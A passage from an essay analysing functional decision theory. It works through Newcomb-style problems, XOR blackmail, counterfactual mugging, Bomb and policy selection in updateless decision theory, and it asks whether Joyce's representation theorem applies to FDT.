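She takes one box if r is above 50.025%, which means that k must be above about 1%.

| Prior chance of one-boxing (k) | Predictor right, given a full box (r) | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
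|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.99% | $999,898 | $1,102 |
| 50% | 99% | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.02% | $91,074 | $910,836 |

An agent who is almost sure that she takes both boxes concludes from the full box that the predictor has made a mistake. She assumes the predictor would also have been mistaken if her function had returned "one box", so the box would have been empty. She therefore takes both boxes, as she expected. An agent who expects to take one box takes only one. With this order, FDT loses an advantage it had in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's choice didn't depend on her prior beliefs about what she would do.

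In *Operationalizing FDT*, Parfit's hitchhiker pays because the agent forgets everything downstream of the node. The same step works for the transparent boxes. What the agent has seen in box B is downstream of the full node, so she forgets it. Her estimate of the predictor's accuracy then returns to 99%, and she takes one box.

### A letter about termites

Setting the node and then conditioning can also lead an FDT agent into a mistake that EDT agents make. In a problem called XOR blackmail, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then receives a letter asking for $1,000 from an honest and infallible predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. He sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay on receiving it, or the house has termites and she won't pay.

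Paying has no effect on whether there are termites. But given that the letter has come, paying is proof that there are none, so an EDT agent pays. The FDT agent intervenes on the node for her response to the letter. Let t be her probability of termites before the letter came.

Pay: t × (−$1,000,000) + (1 − t) × (−$1,000)

Refuse: t × (−$1,000,000)

Refusing is better by (1 − t) × $1,000, because if she would pay, she gets the letter only when the house is sound, and then she loses $1,000 for nothing.

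Now suppose the FDT agent sets the node and then conditions on having the letter, which is downstream of that node. In the "pay" copy, the letter means that she has no termites, so she loses $1,000. In the "refuse" copy, it means that she has them, so she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, as the EDT agent does. A CDT agent also conditions on the letter, but she refuses because the letter isn't downstream of her act and her probability of termites is the same for both options.

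If she conditions on the letter first and then sets the node, she assigns the same probability to termites in both copies. She refuses, unless she is already certain of termites, in which case she is indifferent.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses XOR blackmail to distinguish FDT from EDT. In the 2020 journal version, Levinstein and Soares list the agent's observations among the inputs to her algorithm, but don't say whether she should also update her probabilities on them. Their sums include cases in which no letter arrives, so they don't set the node and then condition on the letter. But they write the probability of termites as P(t), which could be her credence before or after she read the letter.

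They don't need to choose between prior and updated credences, because refusing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever P(t) is. The difference is the full $1,000 because they charge her for paying even when no letter comes. They mention in a note that their preferred version of FDT differs in further ways, but don't say how.

### What belongs in P and what belongs in x

When Yudkowsky and Soares introduce world-models, they allow an agent's model to be "a full Bayesian probability distribution updated on her observations thus far". An agent who starts with such a distribution has conditioned on part of her history before she uses the equation. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say which observations should go into P and which should stay in x.

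The agent has to put some of what she has learned into P. The FDT agent in Newcomb's problem begins by believing that there are two boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and she must have learned this somehow. If she kept everything she had learned in x, P would contain only what she believed before she learned anything, and it would need a probability for every way her life might have gone.

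Whether the agent uses her prior or her updated credences can matter a lot, as a problem called counterfactual mugging shows. A reliable predictor, assumed here to be perfect for simplicity, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him $100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. In this case the coin has landed tails, so he is asking her to pay.

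If P still gives each side of the coin a 50% chance, she sets the node for her response to the request and finds:

Pay: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse: $0

If P already includes the result, heads has probability zero and the prize drops out:

Pay: −$100

Refuse: $0

Suppose the predictor announces the result of the coin toss on Monday and asks for the money on Tuesday. An agent who updates P every night refuses on Tuesday, while an agent who still uses Monday morning's P pays. Both follow equation (4). The predictor can foresee the refusal, so the agent who updates gets nothing when the coin lands heads, while the agent who pays averages $4,950 over both outcomes.

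Here it makes no difference whether the agent conditions before or after she sets the node, because the coin doesn't depend on her function.

| | Transparent boxes | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the node, leave P alone | One box | Refuse | Pay |
| Set the node, then condition | Two boxes | Pay | Refuse |
| Condition, then set the node | One box if k is above about 1% | Refuse, or indifferent | Refuse |

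The forgetting step in *Operationalizing FDT* doesn't get her to pay either. She forgets only what is downstream of her decision function, and the coin flip isn't, so she still knows that the coin landed tails.

The post has a separate rule against ever updating on observations, which it justifies with a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first awakening. Some philosophers think that when she wakes she should consider tails twice as likely as heads, because tails produces twice as many awakenings.

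Suppose at each awakening she can accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. She gives the same answer every time, so she wins twice if the coin lands tails.

Fair coin: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −$0.50

Tails twice as likely: ⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $3 ≈ $0.33

An FDT agent who has updated in this way accepts the bet and loses an average of 50 cents per run of the experiment. She has counted the second awakening twice, once when she raised the probability of tails and again when she added up her winnings. *Operationalizing FDT* notes that EDT has the same problem. It solves the problem by not updating P, though it calls the conflict between FDT and ordinary updating very unfortunate.

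This solution creates a new difficulty, because the agent still has to learn from her own reasoning, or she could never work anything out. She is allowed to change P if she adds 6288 and 1048 in her head, but not if she reads the answer, 7336, off a calculator, because that counts as an observation. The post itself calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly".

The boundary matters if the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. According to the post, an agent following its version of FDT refuses to pay in this case unless she also commits to ignoring what she has worked out.

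### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which leaving P alone seems to have terrible results. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and if the agent takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent. The predictor put the bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. She made only one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so her choice can't affect her reputation or anyone's later behaviour.

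Let D be the number of dollars that avoiding this death is worth to her. She sets the node for her response to seeing the bomb:

Left: −D / 10²⁴

Right: about −$100

Taking Left is better unless D is more than $10²⁶. She therefore takes Left and burns to death. CDT and EDT agents condition on the bomb, compare −D with −$100, and take Right.

MacAskill thinks this is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He says it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the highest utility when you are certain of both the state of the world and what each act will bring you. He expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a similar principle for near certainty would work just as well.

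An agent who conditions on the bomb before setting the node gets no stable answer. If she expects to take Right, the bomb is what an accurate predictor would have left. She infers that there would be no bomb if she took Left, so she takes Left. If she is sure enough that she will take Left, she concludes from the bomb that the predictor made a mistake, so she takes Right. The CDT agent in Death in Damascus is unstable in the same way.

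The calculation also assumes that the simulated agent saw a bomb. One commenter on MacAskill's essay considered a simulation that sees an empty Left box. The prediction then depends on the node for seeing an empty box, where Left is the obvious choice. An FDT agent who sees a bomb is facing a rare error, and she takes Right because the node for seeing a bomb has no arrow to the prediction.

Another commenter said that the agent is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to be facing an error this rare. Suppose that before she looks, she gives a one-in-a-million chance to a hoax in which someone puts a bomb in Left whatever the prediction. Taking Left then has an expected cost of about D / 1,000,000, so she takes Right and loses $100 if D, the value she places on her life, is more than $100 million. FDT therefore recommends Left only to an agent who has almost no doubt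 about the story.

A third commenter thought the numbers in Bomb trigger a known bias. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had one chance in a trillion trillion of burning them to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. By equation (4), the agent then takes Left if the predictor's error rate is below about 9%. This choice is easier to accept, and the bias may explain why Bomb is so shocking. But the agent still knowingly pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100, which violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as much.

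### Commitments made in advance

Several people replied that Guaranteed Payoffs rules out keeping any commitment that would now leave the agent worse off. The traveller who has reached town is certain that paying the driver will only lose him money, so the principle rules out paying. No one known to follow it could make a credible promise.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar argument for one-boxing with transparent boxes. A CDT agent who heard about the problem before the prediction would want to commit to taking one box. She could expect $990,010 with the commitment and $11,000 without it, so it would be worth up to $979,010 to her. They hold that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as if you had. FDT agents do this without having to foresee the problem or pay for a binding contract. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision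 theorists, including Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept that it can be rational to make a commitment and yet irrational to act that way without one.

MacAskill draws a similar distinction between acts and characters, and suggests using CDT to evaluate both. By that standard, it may be best to be someone who pays drivers and resists blackmail, even though the act of paying the driver is a mistake. The argument from commitment doesn't refute this, because it shows only that such a disposition is worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition, which MacAskill denies.

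The rule "act as you would have committed yourself to act" gives no answer until we choose when the imagined commitment takes place. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would commit to paying if she could do so before the toss, but not if her first chance came after it. Choosing a time is much the same as deciding which observations go into P.

### Cooperating across outcomes

The MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* objected that MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs stops an agent from cooperating with herself across different ways the world might turn out. Suppose a good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. If you call it correctly, you can demand $2, and if you don't, you are supposed to pay $1. The predictor honours your demand only if he predicts that you would have paid after losing. Suppose you lose. You are now certain that paying will lose you a dollar,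 so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should refuse. But someone who pays after losing gains an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet, compared with nothing for someone who refuses.

Demski gave a general version of this reply. He thinks we should judge a choice by its expected utility according to the prior that defines the decision problem. By that measure, Left is the better response in Bomb, because agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. He compared MacAskill to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, then complains that taking the bet was irrational. The MIRI employee similarly compared MacAskill's objection to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed.

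In these comparisons, the gambler and the passengers had to choose before they knew the result, but the agent in Bomb sees the bomb before choosing and can still take Right. A passenger who learned at the gate that the plane was going to crash wouldn't board it, however safe flying is on average. Demski's measure may be right, but we can't establish it with examples in which the information comes too late to use.

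MacAskill also doubted that expected utility under the prior is the right measure. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He thought judging by the prior would mean choosing avocado. Demski replied that we use the prior to evaluate responses to information. Even under the prior, choosing hummus after finding that you like it better has a higher expected utility than choosing avocado after the same finding. Demski is right, and equation (4) gives the same answer, for the same reason that the agent in the umbrella example takes an umbrella when she sees rain.

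Commenters on MacAskill's essay also discussed an agent who cares only about herself. If the predictor's simulation is conscious and sees a bomb, an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. She might reason that she should take Right, because she is about to vanish anyway if she is the simulation, and Left will kill her if she is real. A utility function over complete histories of the world can't express this selfishness, because a history doesn't specify which person in it is "me". V in equation (4) is a function of outcomes, so it has the same limitation unless the outcomes specify which person she is.

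A second commenter answered that before opening her eyes, even this selfish agent would have wanted to commit to Left. The first agreed, but said she could still reasonably choose Right because she had made no such commitment.

### Where the problem begins

Demski recognized that MacAskill describes Bomb from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb. He answered that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. In Bomb, that means including the prediction and its error rate, and an agent should use the probabilities from before the prediction. The MIRI employee likewise said that FDT agents do well from the "natural" starting point, not from every one. But he added that considering outcomes you already know didn't happen needs a justification, and that he hadn't found the case for it as compelling as he would like.

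But a situation can have more than one natural beginning. In counterfactual mugging, we could start before the toss, or when the agent first hears that the predictor exists, which might be after the coin has landed. Someone who hears about the game and the result in the same sentence never knew the rules while thinking heads was still possible. She can still construct a prior on which heads is possible by imagining that she had heard only the rules, but equation (4) doesn't require this.

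Demski also pointed out that CDT and EDT agents would see no difference if we removed the predictor from Bomb and said only that Left is fatal and Right costs $100. An FDT agent would see a completely different problem, and she would take Right.

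## Choosing a policy instead of an action

An agent who uses equation (4) sets her decision function's output only for the observation she has made. Her outputs for other observations keep their probabilities from P unless G has an arrow to them. Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy. A policy is a mapping from observations to actions, such as "take an umbrella if it rains and leave it at home if it's dry". The agent finds the best policy, then does what it prescribes for the observation she has made.

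Yudkowsky and Soares leave this version out of their calculations to keep the exposition simple, and they give no equation for it. The following is a reconstruction from their description:

π\* = argmax_π E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = π))  (5)

FDT(P, G, x) = π\*(x)

The function node in (5) no longer has x in its name, and its value is a policy instead of a single action. The agent uses x only at the end, to look up her action. The formula in MacDermott and colleagues' paper has the same form, with the agent setting the variable RULE.

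Wei Dai had already made this change to updateless decision theory, one of FDT's forerunners. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states both versions formally. In the original version, UDT1, the agent receives an input X and calculates the expected utility of each output Y:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

E is a possible history of everything the agent cares about, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if she were to output Y on receiving X. In the revised version, UDT1.1, she evaluates whole mappings f:

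EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent finds the best mapping f\* without using X and then returns f\*(X). McAllister doesn't say how she gets the probabilities M, which he calls her "mathematical intuition". In equation (5), she gets them by applying *do* to the graph G. Dai would prefer to get them by conditioning, according to a remark by Soares quoted in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*.

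### Setting every output together

When an agent sets the policy node to π, she in effect sets all the nodes of equation (4) at once, giving the node for each observation x the value π(x), so she no longer needs beliefs about what she would do on other observations. In the problem with two transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares needed q, the probability that she takes both boxes if box B is empty. With equation (5), she instead compares four policies, and the best is to take one box if box B is full and both if it is empty.

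The two versions agree if the best output for each observation doesn't depend on what the agent would do on the others. In the umbrella example, her choice in the rain doesn't affect how well she does in dry weather, so the best policy combines the best choice for each. With the transparent boxes, her outputs interact because the size of the advantage from taking one box depends on q, but no value of q makes taking both boxes better.

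An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities may need policies even in such easy cases. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, and an experimenter tells one to press button 1 and the other to press button 2. They get $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other copy does, so agents using equation (4) obey. But a program that looks for a proof that obeying the instruction to press button 1 leads to $500 may not find one, because the payment also depends on what it outputs when given the other instruction. If it searches through policies, it can prove that obeying both instructions leads to $500. The proof search that Soares and Fallenstein describe looks for policies.

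### Two copies with different labels

Dai had assumed that an agent who chose the best output for each input would find the best overall mapping from inputs to outputs, because she would account for the logical correlations between instances of herself. He gave a counterexample in the post *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. Two copies of an agent are labeled 1 and 2. Each sees her own label and chooses A or B without communicating with the other, and they win a prize only if they choose differently. Suppose the prize is $10 and both copies want it equally, whoever receives it.

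If the copies use equation (4), copy 1 sets the node for label 1. Let r be the probability that her function outputs B on label 2. With no arrow between the two nodes, her options are worth:

A: r × $10

B: (1 − r) × $10

Copy 1 chooses A if she thinks copy 2 will probably choose B, and B if she thinks copy 2 will probably choose A. Copy 2 does the same with her belief about copy 1. Both copies have the same P, so there are four cases.

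| Likely output on label 1, according to P | Likely output on label 2, according to P | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | B | $10 |
| B | A | B | A | $10 |
| A | A | B | B | $0 |
| B | B | A | A | $0 |

The two copies win only if P assigns a high probability to their choosing differently. But nothing in the problem favours one label over the other, so P would naturally treat them alike. If P gives every output a 50% chance, each copy values both A and B at $5. If they then break the tie alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. Adding an arrow that makes one copy's output match the other's doesn't help, because then neither option can win.

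One could require P to be accurate about the function's outputs, but this amounts to solving the game before writing P down. If the agent is certain that she outputs A on both labels, both copies choose B, so her belief is false. The only certain beliefs that turn out true are "A on 1 and B on 2" and the reverse. The copies win with either, but someone still has to find these beliefs and pick one.

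With equation (5), the copies compare four policies. "A on both" and "B on both" are worth nothing, while "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are worth $10 each. Since the last two tie for best, the copies need the same rule for breaking ties. If they take whichever of the two comes first alphabetically, copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they win. They settle on the same policy because neither uses her label until after she has chosen a policy. If each copy broke the tie by tossing her own coin, they would win only half the time.

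Without the labels, choosing a policy wouldn't help. Schwarz describes a game between two perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings, who can be certain that they will choose the same option. Each gets 2 if they choose differently, 1 if both choose option 2, and 0 if both choose option 1. He suggests that option 2 is better and would like to reach this conclusion even with CDT, but isn't sure how. The duplicates make the same observation, so any policy gives them the same action. With either equation, they choose option 2 and get 1 each. If the duplicates had different labels and used equation (5), they could assign a different option to each label and get 2 each.

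### A belief that makes itself true

In Dai's game, an agent who is certain of the wrong policy has false beliefs about herself, and she could in principle discover that they are false. In other problems, she is misled by a true belief.

Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result, and she then chooses A or B. The predictor has worked out what she would choose after heads and after tails, and he pays her based on both choices whichever way the coin lands.

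| | A after tails | B after tails |
|---|---|---|
| A after heads | $10 | $0 |
| B after heads | $0 | $4 |

The agent sees heads and uses equation (4). Let b be the probability that she would choose B after tails. If there is no arrow between her two outputs, her options are worth:

A: (1 − b) × $10

B: b × $4

B is better if b is above 5/7, or about 71%. If she is 90% sure that she would choose B after tails, B is worth $3.60 and A is worth $1. After tails, she makes the same calculation using her belief about heads. So an agent who is more than 5/7 sure that she chooses B in each case will do so, and she gets $4 instead of $10. If she then revises P to match her behaviour, she becomes even surer that she will choose B.

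An agent using equation (5) compares $10, $0, $0 and $4, and chooses A after both results, whatever she believed about herself beforehand.

In a similar example from LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenters simulate what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and give her nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT1 agent may take the $10, depending on her prior, but a UDT1.1 agent always takes the $20. By equation (4), an agent takes the $10 if she is more than two-thirds sure that she would have taken it after the other result.

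Soares concluded in the MIRI exchange that nobody can manipulate an FDT agent by changing her beliefs about what she will do. Under equation (4), this is true only of beliefs about the output she is setting. Someone who convinces her that she would choose B after tails can make her choose B after heads.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own. If we treat the agent after heads and the agent after tails as two players with the same payoffs, "A after both" and "B after both" are each Nash equilibria. An agent who uses equation (4) with accurate beliefs can end up in either. The best policy is an equilibrium, because if changing one output could improve it, it wouldn't be the best. So an agent who uses equation (4) has no reason to depart from the best policy on one observation if no arrows join her outputs and she is sure that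 she follows that policy on every other observation. But equation (4) gives her no way to arrive at that belief.

Arrows between her outputs would only partly fix this. Suppose G has an arrow that makes her output after tails copy her output after heads. After heads, A is worth $10 and B is worth $4, so she chooses A. But after tails, she sets the tails node, which has no arrow to the heads node, so she chooses B if she still thinks she would choose B after heads. An arrow in each direction would form a loop, which the standard version of Pearl's method doesn't allow. The arrow would also have to differ from problem to problem, since the copies in Dai's game need different outputs. With equation (5), she needs no such arrows because one node contains all her outputs.

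### Whether the difference requires several agents

In the same footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that choosing policies instead of actions makes a difference only in problems with several agents, "so far as we can tell". The coin game, which has one agent and a predictor, is a counterexample unless the predictor also counts as an agent. But if it does, Newcomb's problem has several agents too, as do most of the problems that separate FDT from its rivals.

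We can construct another counterexample, without a predictor, from a case in Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. An agent values getting fit at $1,000,000, which would take a few dozen visits to the gym, but she hates exercise and values skipping a visit at $1,000. They argue that an FDT agent goes to the gym, because if her decision this week is relevantly like her decision next week, she should assume that she will make the same choice both times.

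Suppose she needs thirty visits in thirty weeks, and each week she knows only which week it is. Every week then has its own function node. Let g be the probability, according to P, that she goes in all of the other 29 weeks. If no arrows join the weeks, going this week adds g × $1,000,000 to her expected utility and skipping adds $1,000, so she goes only if g is above 0.1%. If she is sure she will always skip, she skips every week and ends up with $30,000. An agent using equation (5) can compare this with the $1,000,000 she would get by always going, so she goes every week.

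This result depends on her not remembering her earlier visits. If she remembered them, she could reason backwards from the last week. After 29 visits, one more would be worth $1,000,000, so with an accurate P she would expect to go that week. She would then have reason to go the week before, and so on back to the first week.

One could defend the footnotes by treating her as a different agent each week, and the agent in the coin game as two agents, one for each result. That would make the claim true but nearly empty, since one person would count as several agents whenever her outputs interact.

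Equation (5) doesn't solve the difficulty in some problems that clearly have several agents. It sets the outputs of one function, with one P and one G, but agents who want different things have different function nodes. Suppose two agents reason alike, but each cares only about her own money. Each chooses C or D. If they choose the same letter, neither gets anything. Otherwise, the one who chose D gets $5 and the one who chose C gets $4. Each agent still has to rely on P to predict what the other will do, and equation (5) contains no rule for deciding which of them should choose C and accept the smaller amount.

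The smoking lesion problem has only one agent, but it has the same feature, because a policy for the function she is running doesn't set the output of another function she might have been running.

### The number of policies

The number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. An agent using equation (4) evaluates only two options after her observation, and could prepare an answer for all ten observations with twenty evaluations. In the gym example, where the agent chooses whether to go in each of thirty weeks, there are more than a billion policies.

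The number of policies grows far faster if the agent makes observations one after another and remembers them. Suppose she makes one of two possible observations at each of ten steps and acts after each. Her policy must then specify an action for every sequence of observations she might have made so far. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 such sequences. The number of policies is 2²⁰⁴⁶, which has 616 digits.

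McAllister points out that she has to find the best policy only once, because if she remembers it, she doesn't need any more expected-utility calculations. He also limits her to mappings that, for all she knows, she might be implementing, which could be far fewer than the total. And if her outputs don't interact, she can choose the best action for each observation separately. But how much these shortcuts help depends on the problem. If a predictor pays her only for having one particular policy out of the 1,024, she may learn nothing about the rest by evaluating some of them.

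Equation (5) also needs an assumption that equation (4) doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares allow infinitely many possible observation histories but only finitely many actions, so an agent using equation (4) always has a best action, while an agent using equation (5) may have no best policy. Suppose the possible observations are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a predictor finds the lowest number n on which the agent would output A. He pays her 1 − 1/n dollars, or nothing if she would never output A. No policy is best, because she could always get more by choosing a policy that first outputs A on a higher number. To guarantee that a best policy exists, the reconstruction has to restrict the observations to a finite set or add some other condition.

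### Policies with prior or updated credences

Because the agent doesn't use x until the last step of equation (5), it is natural to take P as her prior. LessWrong defines the best policy as the one that is best by the agent's prior beliefs, and McAllister's agent chooses her mapping before using her input. But an agent could instead condition P on what she has observed, find the policy with the highest expected utility under the updated probabilities, and do what it prescribes.

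If she conditions P before giving it to her decision function, the function node has a different name after heads than after tails, so setting a policy for one of these functions doesn't set it for the other. She can avoid this by giving the function her prior along with x and updating inside the calculation.

Choosing a policy and using the prior have separate effects, as the coin game and counterfactual mugging show. In the coin game, the predictor pays the same whichever way the coin lands, so updating on the result changes nothing. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who updates on tails gives no weight to the $10,000 she might have won after heads, so any policy that includes paying loses her $100.

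| | Coin game | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Set one output, prior credences | B if more than 5/7 sure of B on the other result | Pay |
| Set one output, updated credences | B if more than 5/7 sure of B on the other result | Refuse |
| Set a policy, prior credences | A | Pay |
| Set a policy, updated credences | A | Refuse |

The agent avoids the worse result in the coin game by choosing both outputs together, and she pays in counterfactual mugging because she decides using her prior.

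LessWrong explains updateless decision theory with an example in which Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. He then steals something small. Carrying out the threat now would only make Alice worse off, so a CDT agent in her place would not retaliate. Standard game theory rules out equilibria that rely on threats the person making them would have no reason to carry out. According to updateless decision theory, Alice should be the sort of person who follows through, provided that Bob seldom steals from such people.

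Suppose a theft costs Alice $10 and taking revenge costs her another $100. Bob has a 1% chance of stealing if she would take revenge and a 50% chance if she wouldn't. Before any theft, her expected loss is 0.01 × $110 = $1.10 if she would take revenge and 0.5 × $10 = $5 if she wouldn't. Alice doesn't need to choose a whole policy to be the sort of person who follows through. She would also take revenge if she used equation (4), because Bob responds to only one of her outputs, the one for when he steals. If she instead sets that output and then conditions on the theft, revenge leaves her $110 worse off and letting it go only $10, so she lets it go. She would do the same if she set a whole policy and then conditioned on the theft.

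An agent who sets policies with updated credences can also fail to coordinate with herself, because a different policy may look best after each observation. This can happen in a version of the coin game where the payments depend on the toss. After heads, the predictor pays $10 if she would choose A both times and $4 if she would choose B both times. After tails, he swaps these amounts. He still pays nothing if her two choices differ.

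If she updates on heads, "A after both" looks best, so she chooses A. If she updates on tails, "B after both" looks best, so she chooses B. Because her choices differ, she gets nothing however the coin lands. If she instead uses her prior, she values each of these policies at 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $4 = $7. She then averages $7, as long as she breaks the tie the same way after heads as after tails.

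## Whether the definition satisfies Joyce's representation theorem

An agent can work out equation (4) for any world-model that has a function node, but she still needs a reason to choose by the result. Decision theorists often defend a rule with a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares don't prove such a theorem for FDT, but say that James Joyce's 1999 theorem already covers it.

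### What the theorem shows

Suppose a friend can choose between a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads. If she prefers the rain ticket, she presumably thinks rain is more than 50% likely. From enough choices like this, you could work out her probabilities and utilities, provided her preferences were consistent. If she preferred tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea, no utilities would fit. A representation theorem shows that for any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities by which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

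Evidential decision theorists already had a representation theorem, due to Ethan Bolker. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) wrote that the main foundational weakness of CDT had always been the lack of an adequate one, and he set out to supply it. His theorem starts from an agent's preferences and probabilities under a supposition. Let P(B ‖ A) be the probability she gives to B when she supposes A. If her preferences and probabilities satisfy the theorem's axioms, she values an option by supposing it and averaging the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under that supposition. We get EDT if we read the double bar as conditioning, and CDT if we read it as causal supposition.

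Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Joyce left the kind of supposition as a free parameter, and that FDT supplies a third kind. They quote his remark that decision theories disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate her actions, not about what she should value.

But the parameter isn't completely free. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the statement of Joyce's theorem begins with two conditions on supposition. One is that the supposed probabilities are coherent, so that the probabilities of exclusive alternatives add up and whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. The other is that supposing something makes it certain:

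P(A ‖ A) = 1

When A is an act, EDT and CDT agents both meet the certainty condition, because conditioning on an act and setting ACT each make the act certain. An FDT agent sets a different variable, so we have to check whether setting it also makes the act certain.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares take the following case from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program to publish it, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, it sends the agent a letter, and nobody can stop it unless the agent wires the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want to expose herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter.

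An agent who follows CDT or EDT pays, because she conditions on the letter and compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program.

An FDT agent who has received the letter sets the node for her response to it. Suppose the blackmailer always recognizes people who would pay, but has a 0.0009 chance of mistaking someone who would refuse for one of them.

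| | Node set to "pay" | Node set to "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Letter arrives | 100% | 0.09% |
| Agent receives the letter and pays | 100% | 0% |
| Agent receives the letter and refuses | 0% | 0.09% |
| No letter arrives | 0% | 99.91% |
| Expected loss | $1,000 | 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 |

She refuses, even though the letter shows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. If the error rate is e, refusing has an expected cost of e × $1,000,000, so she switches to paying when e rises above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that she pays at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They probably meant 0.11%, which makes the cost $1,100.)

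### Supposing an output is not supposing an act

When the agent sets the node to "refuse", she almost never refuses a blackmailer in the resulting hypothetical, because no letter comes in 99.91% of cases. If the blackmailer were a perfect predictor, she would evaluate refusal using only cases in which she doesn't refuse anybody.

Schwarz argues from cases like this that FDT can't be a new reading of "if the agent did a, then o would result". On any ordinary reading, "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true. Joyce's certainty condition requires the probability of refusing to be 1 on the supposition that she refuses, but here it is 0.0009. Schwarz also repeats his earlier objection that supposing a mathematical falsehood makes the agent's probabilities incoherent. If he is right on both points, FDT fails both opening conditions.

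Schwarz also notes that if Yudkowsky and Soares did mean to suppose the act, FDT would be a special case of CDT as conceived by Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, and Joyce, who all value an act by what would be the case if the agent chose it. Yudkowsky and Soares would also have to defend some odd claims about English. If an agent can see that box B is empty and someone asks what she would get by taking only that box, the natural answer is nothing, but on this interpretation of FDT the answer is a million dollars. Schwarz allows, crediting Terry Horgan, that the question may have a reading on which she would get the million when the predictor is very reliable, but he thinks the ordinary reading is still available.

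A defender could instead describe the act as "not wiring any money". This happens in every case once the node is set to "refuse", whether or not a letter comes, so the certainty condition holds. This description works for blackmail, but the approach doesn't work in general. In the umbrella example, the agent gave rain a 30% chance before she looked out of the window. If she leaves her umbrella at home on dry days, setting the rain node to "umbrella" gives her only a 30% chance of taking one. In the smoking lesion problem, suppose an agent thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion and would refrain from smoking without it. Setting the node for a smoker's tastes to "smoke" then gives her only a 20% chance of smoking.

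So the condition can fail in ordinary problems. It holds in Newcomb's problem, where one node always controls the act, but it can fail whenever the agent's world-model has several function nodes and she sets only one of them. In the blackmail case, she could restore the condition by setting the node and then conditioning on the letter, but she would be comparing a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, so she would pay.

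Yudkowsky and Soares come close to acknowledging this when they claim that Joyce's theorem applies. They say there that FDT constrains what an agent thinks would happen if she took different actions "and/or" made different observations. An agent who supposes only an act doesn't need to imagine different observations.

### Treating outputs as the options

Schwarz recommends that the authors drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act. They should say instead that she values an act by supposing that FDT outputs it. This suggests a repair, in which the options in Joyce's theorem are outputs instead of acts. Let F = a be the claim that the agent's function outputs a on her observation. Then

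P(F = a ‖ F = a) = 1

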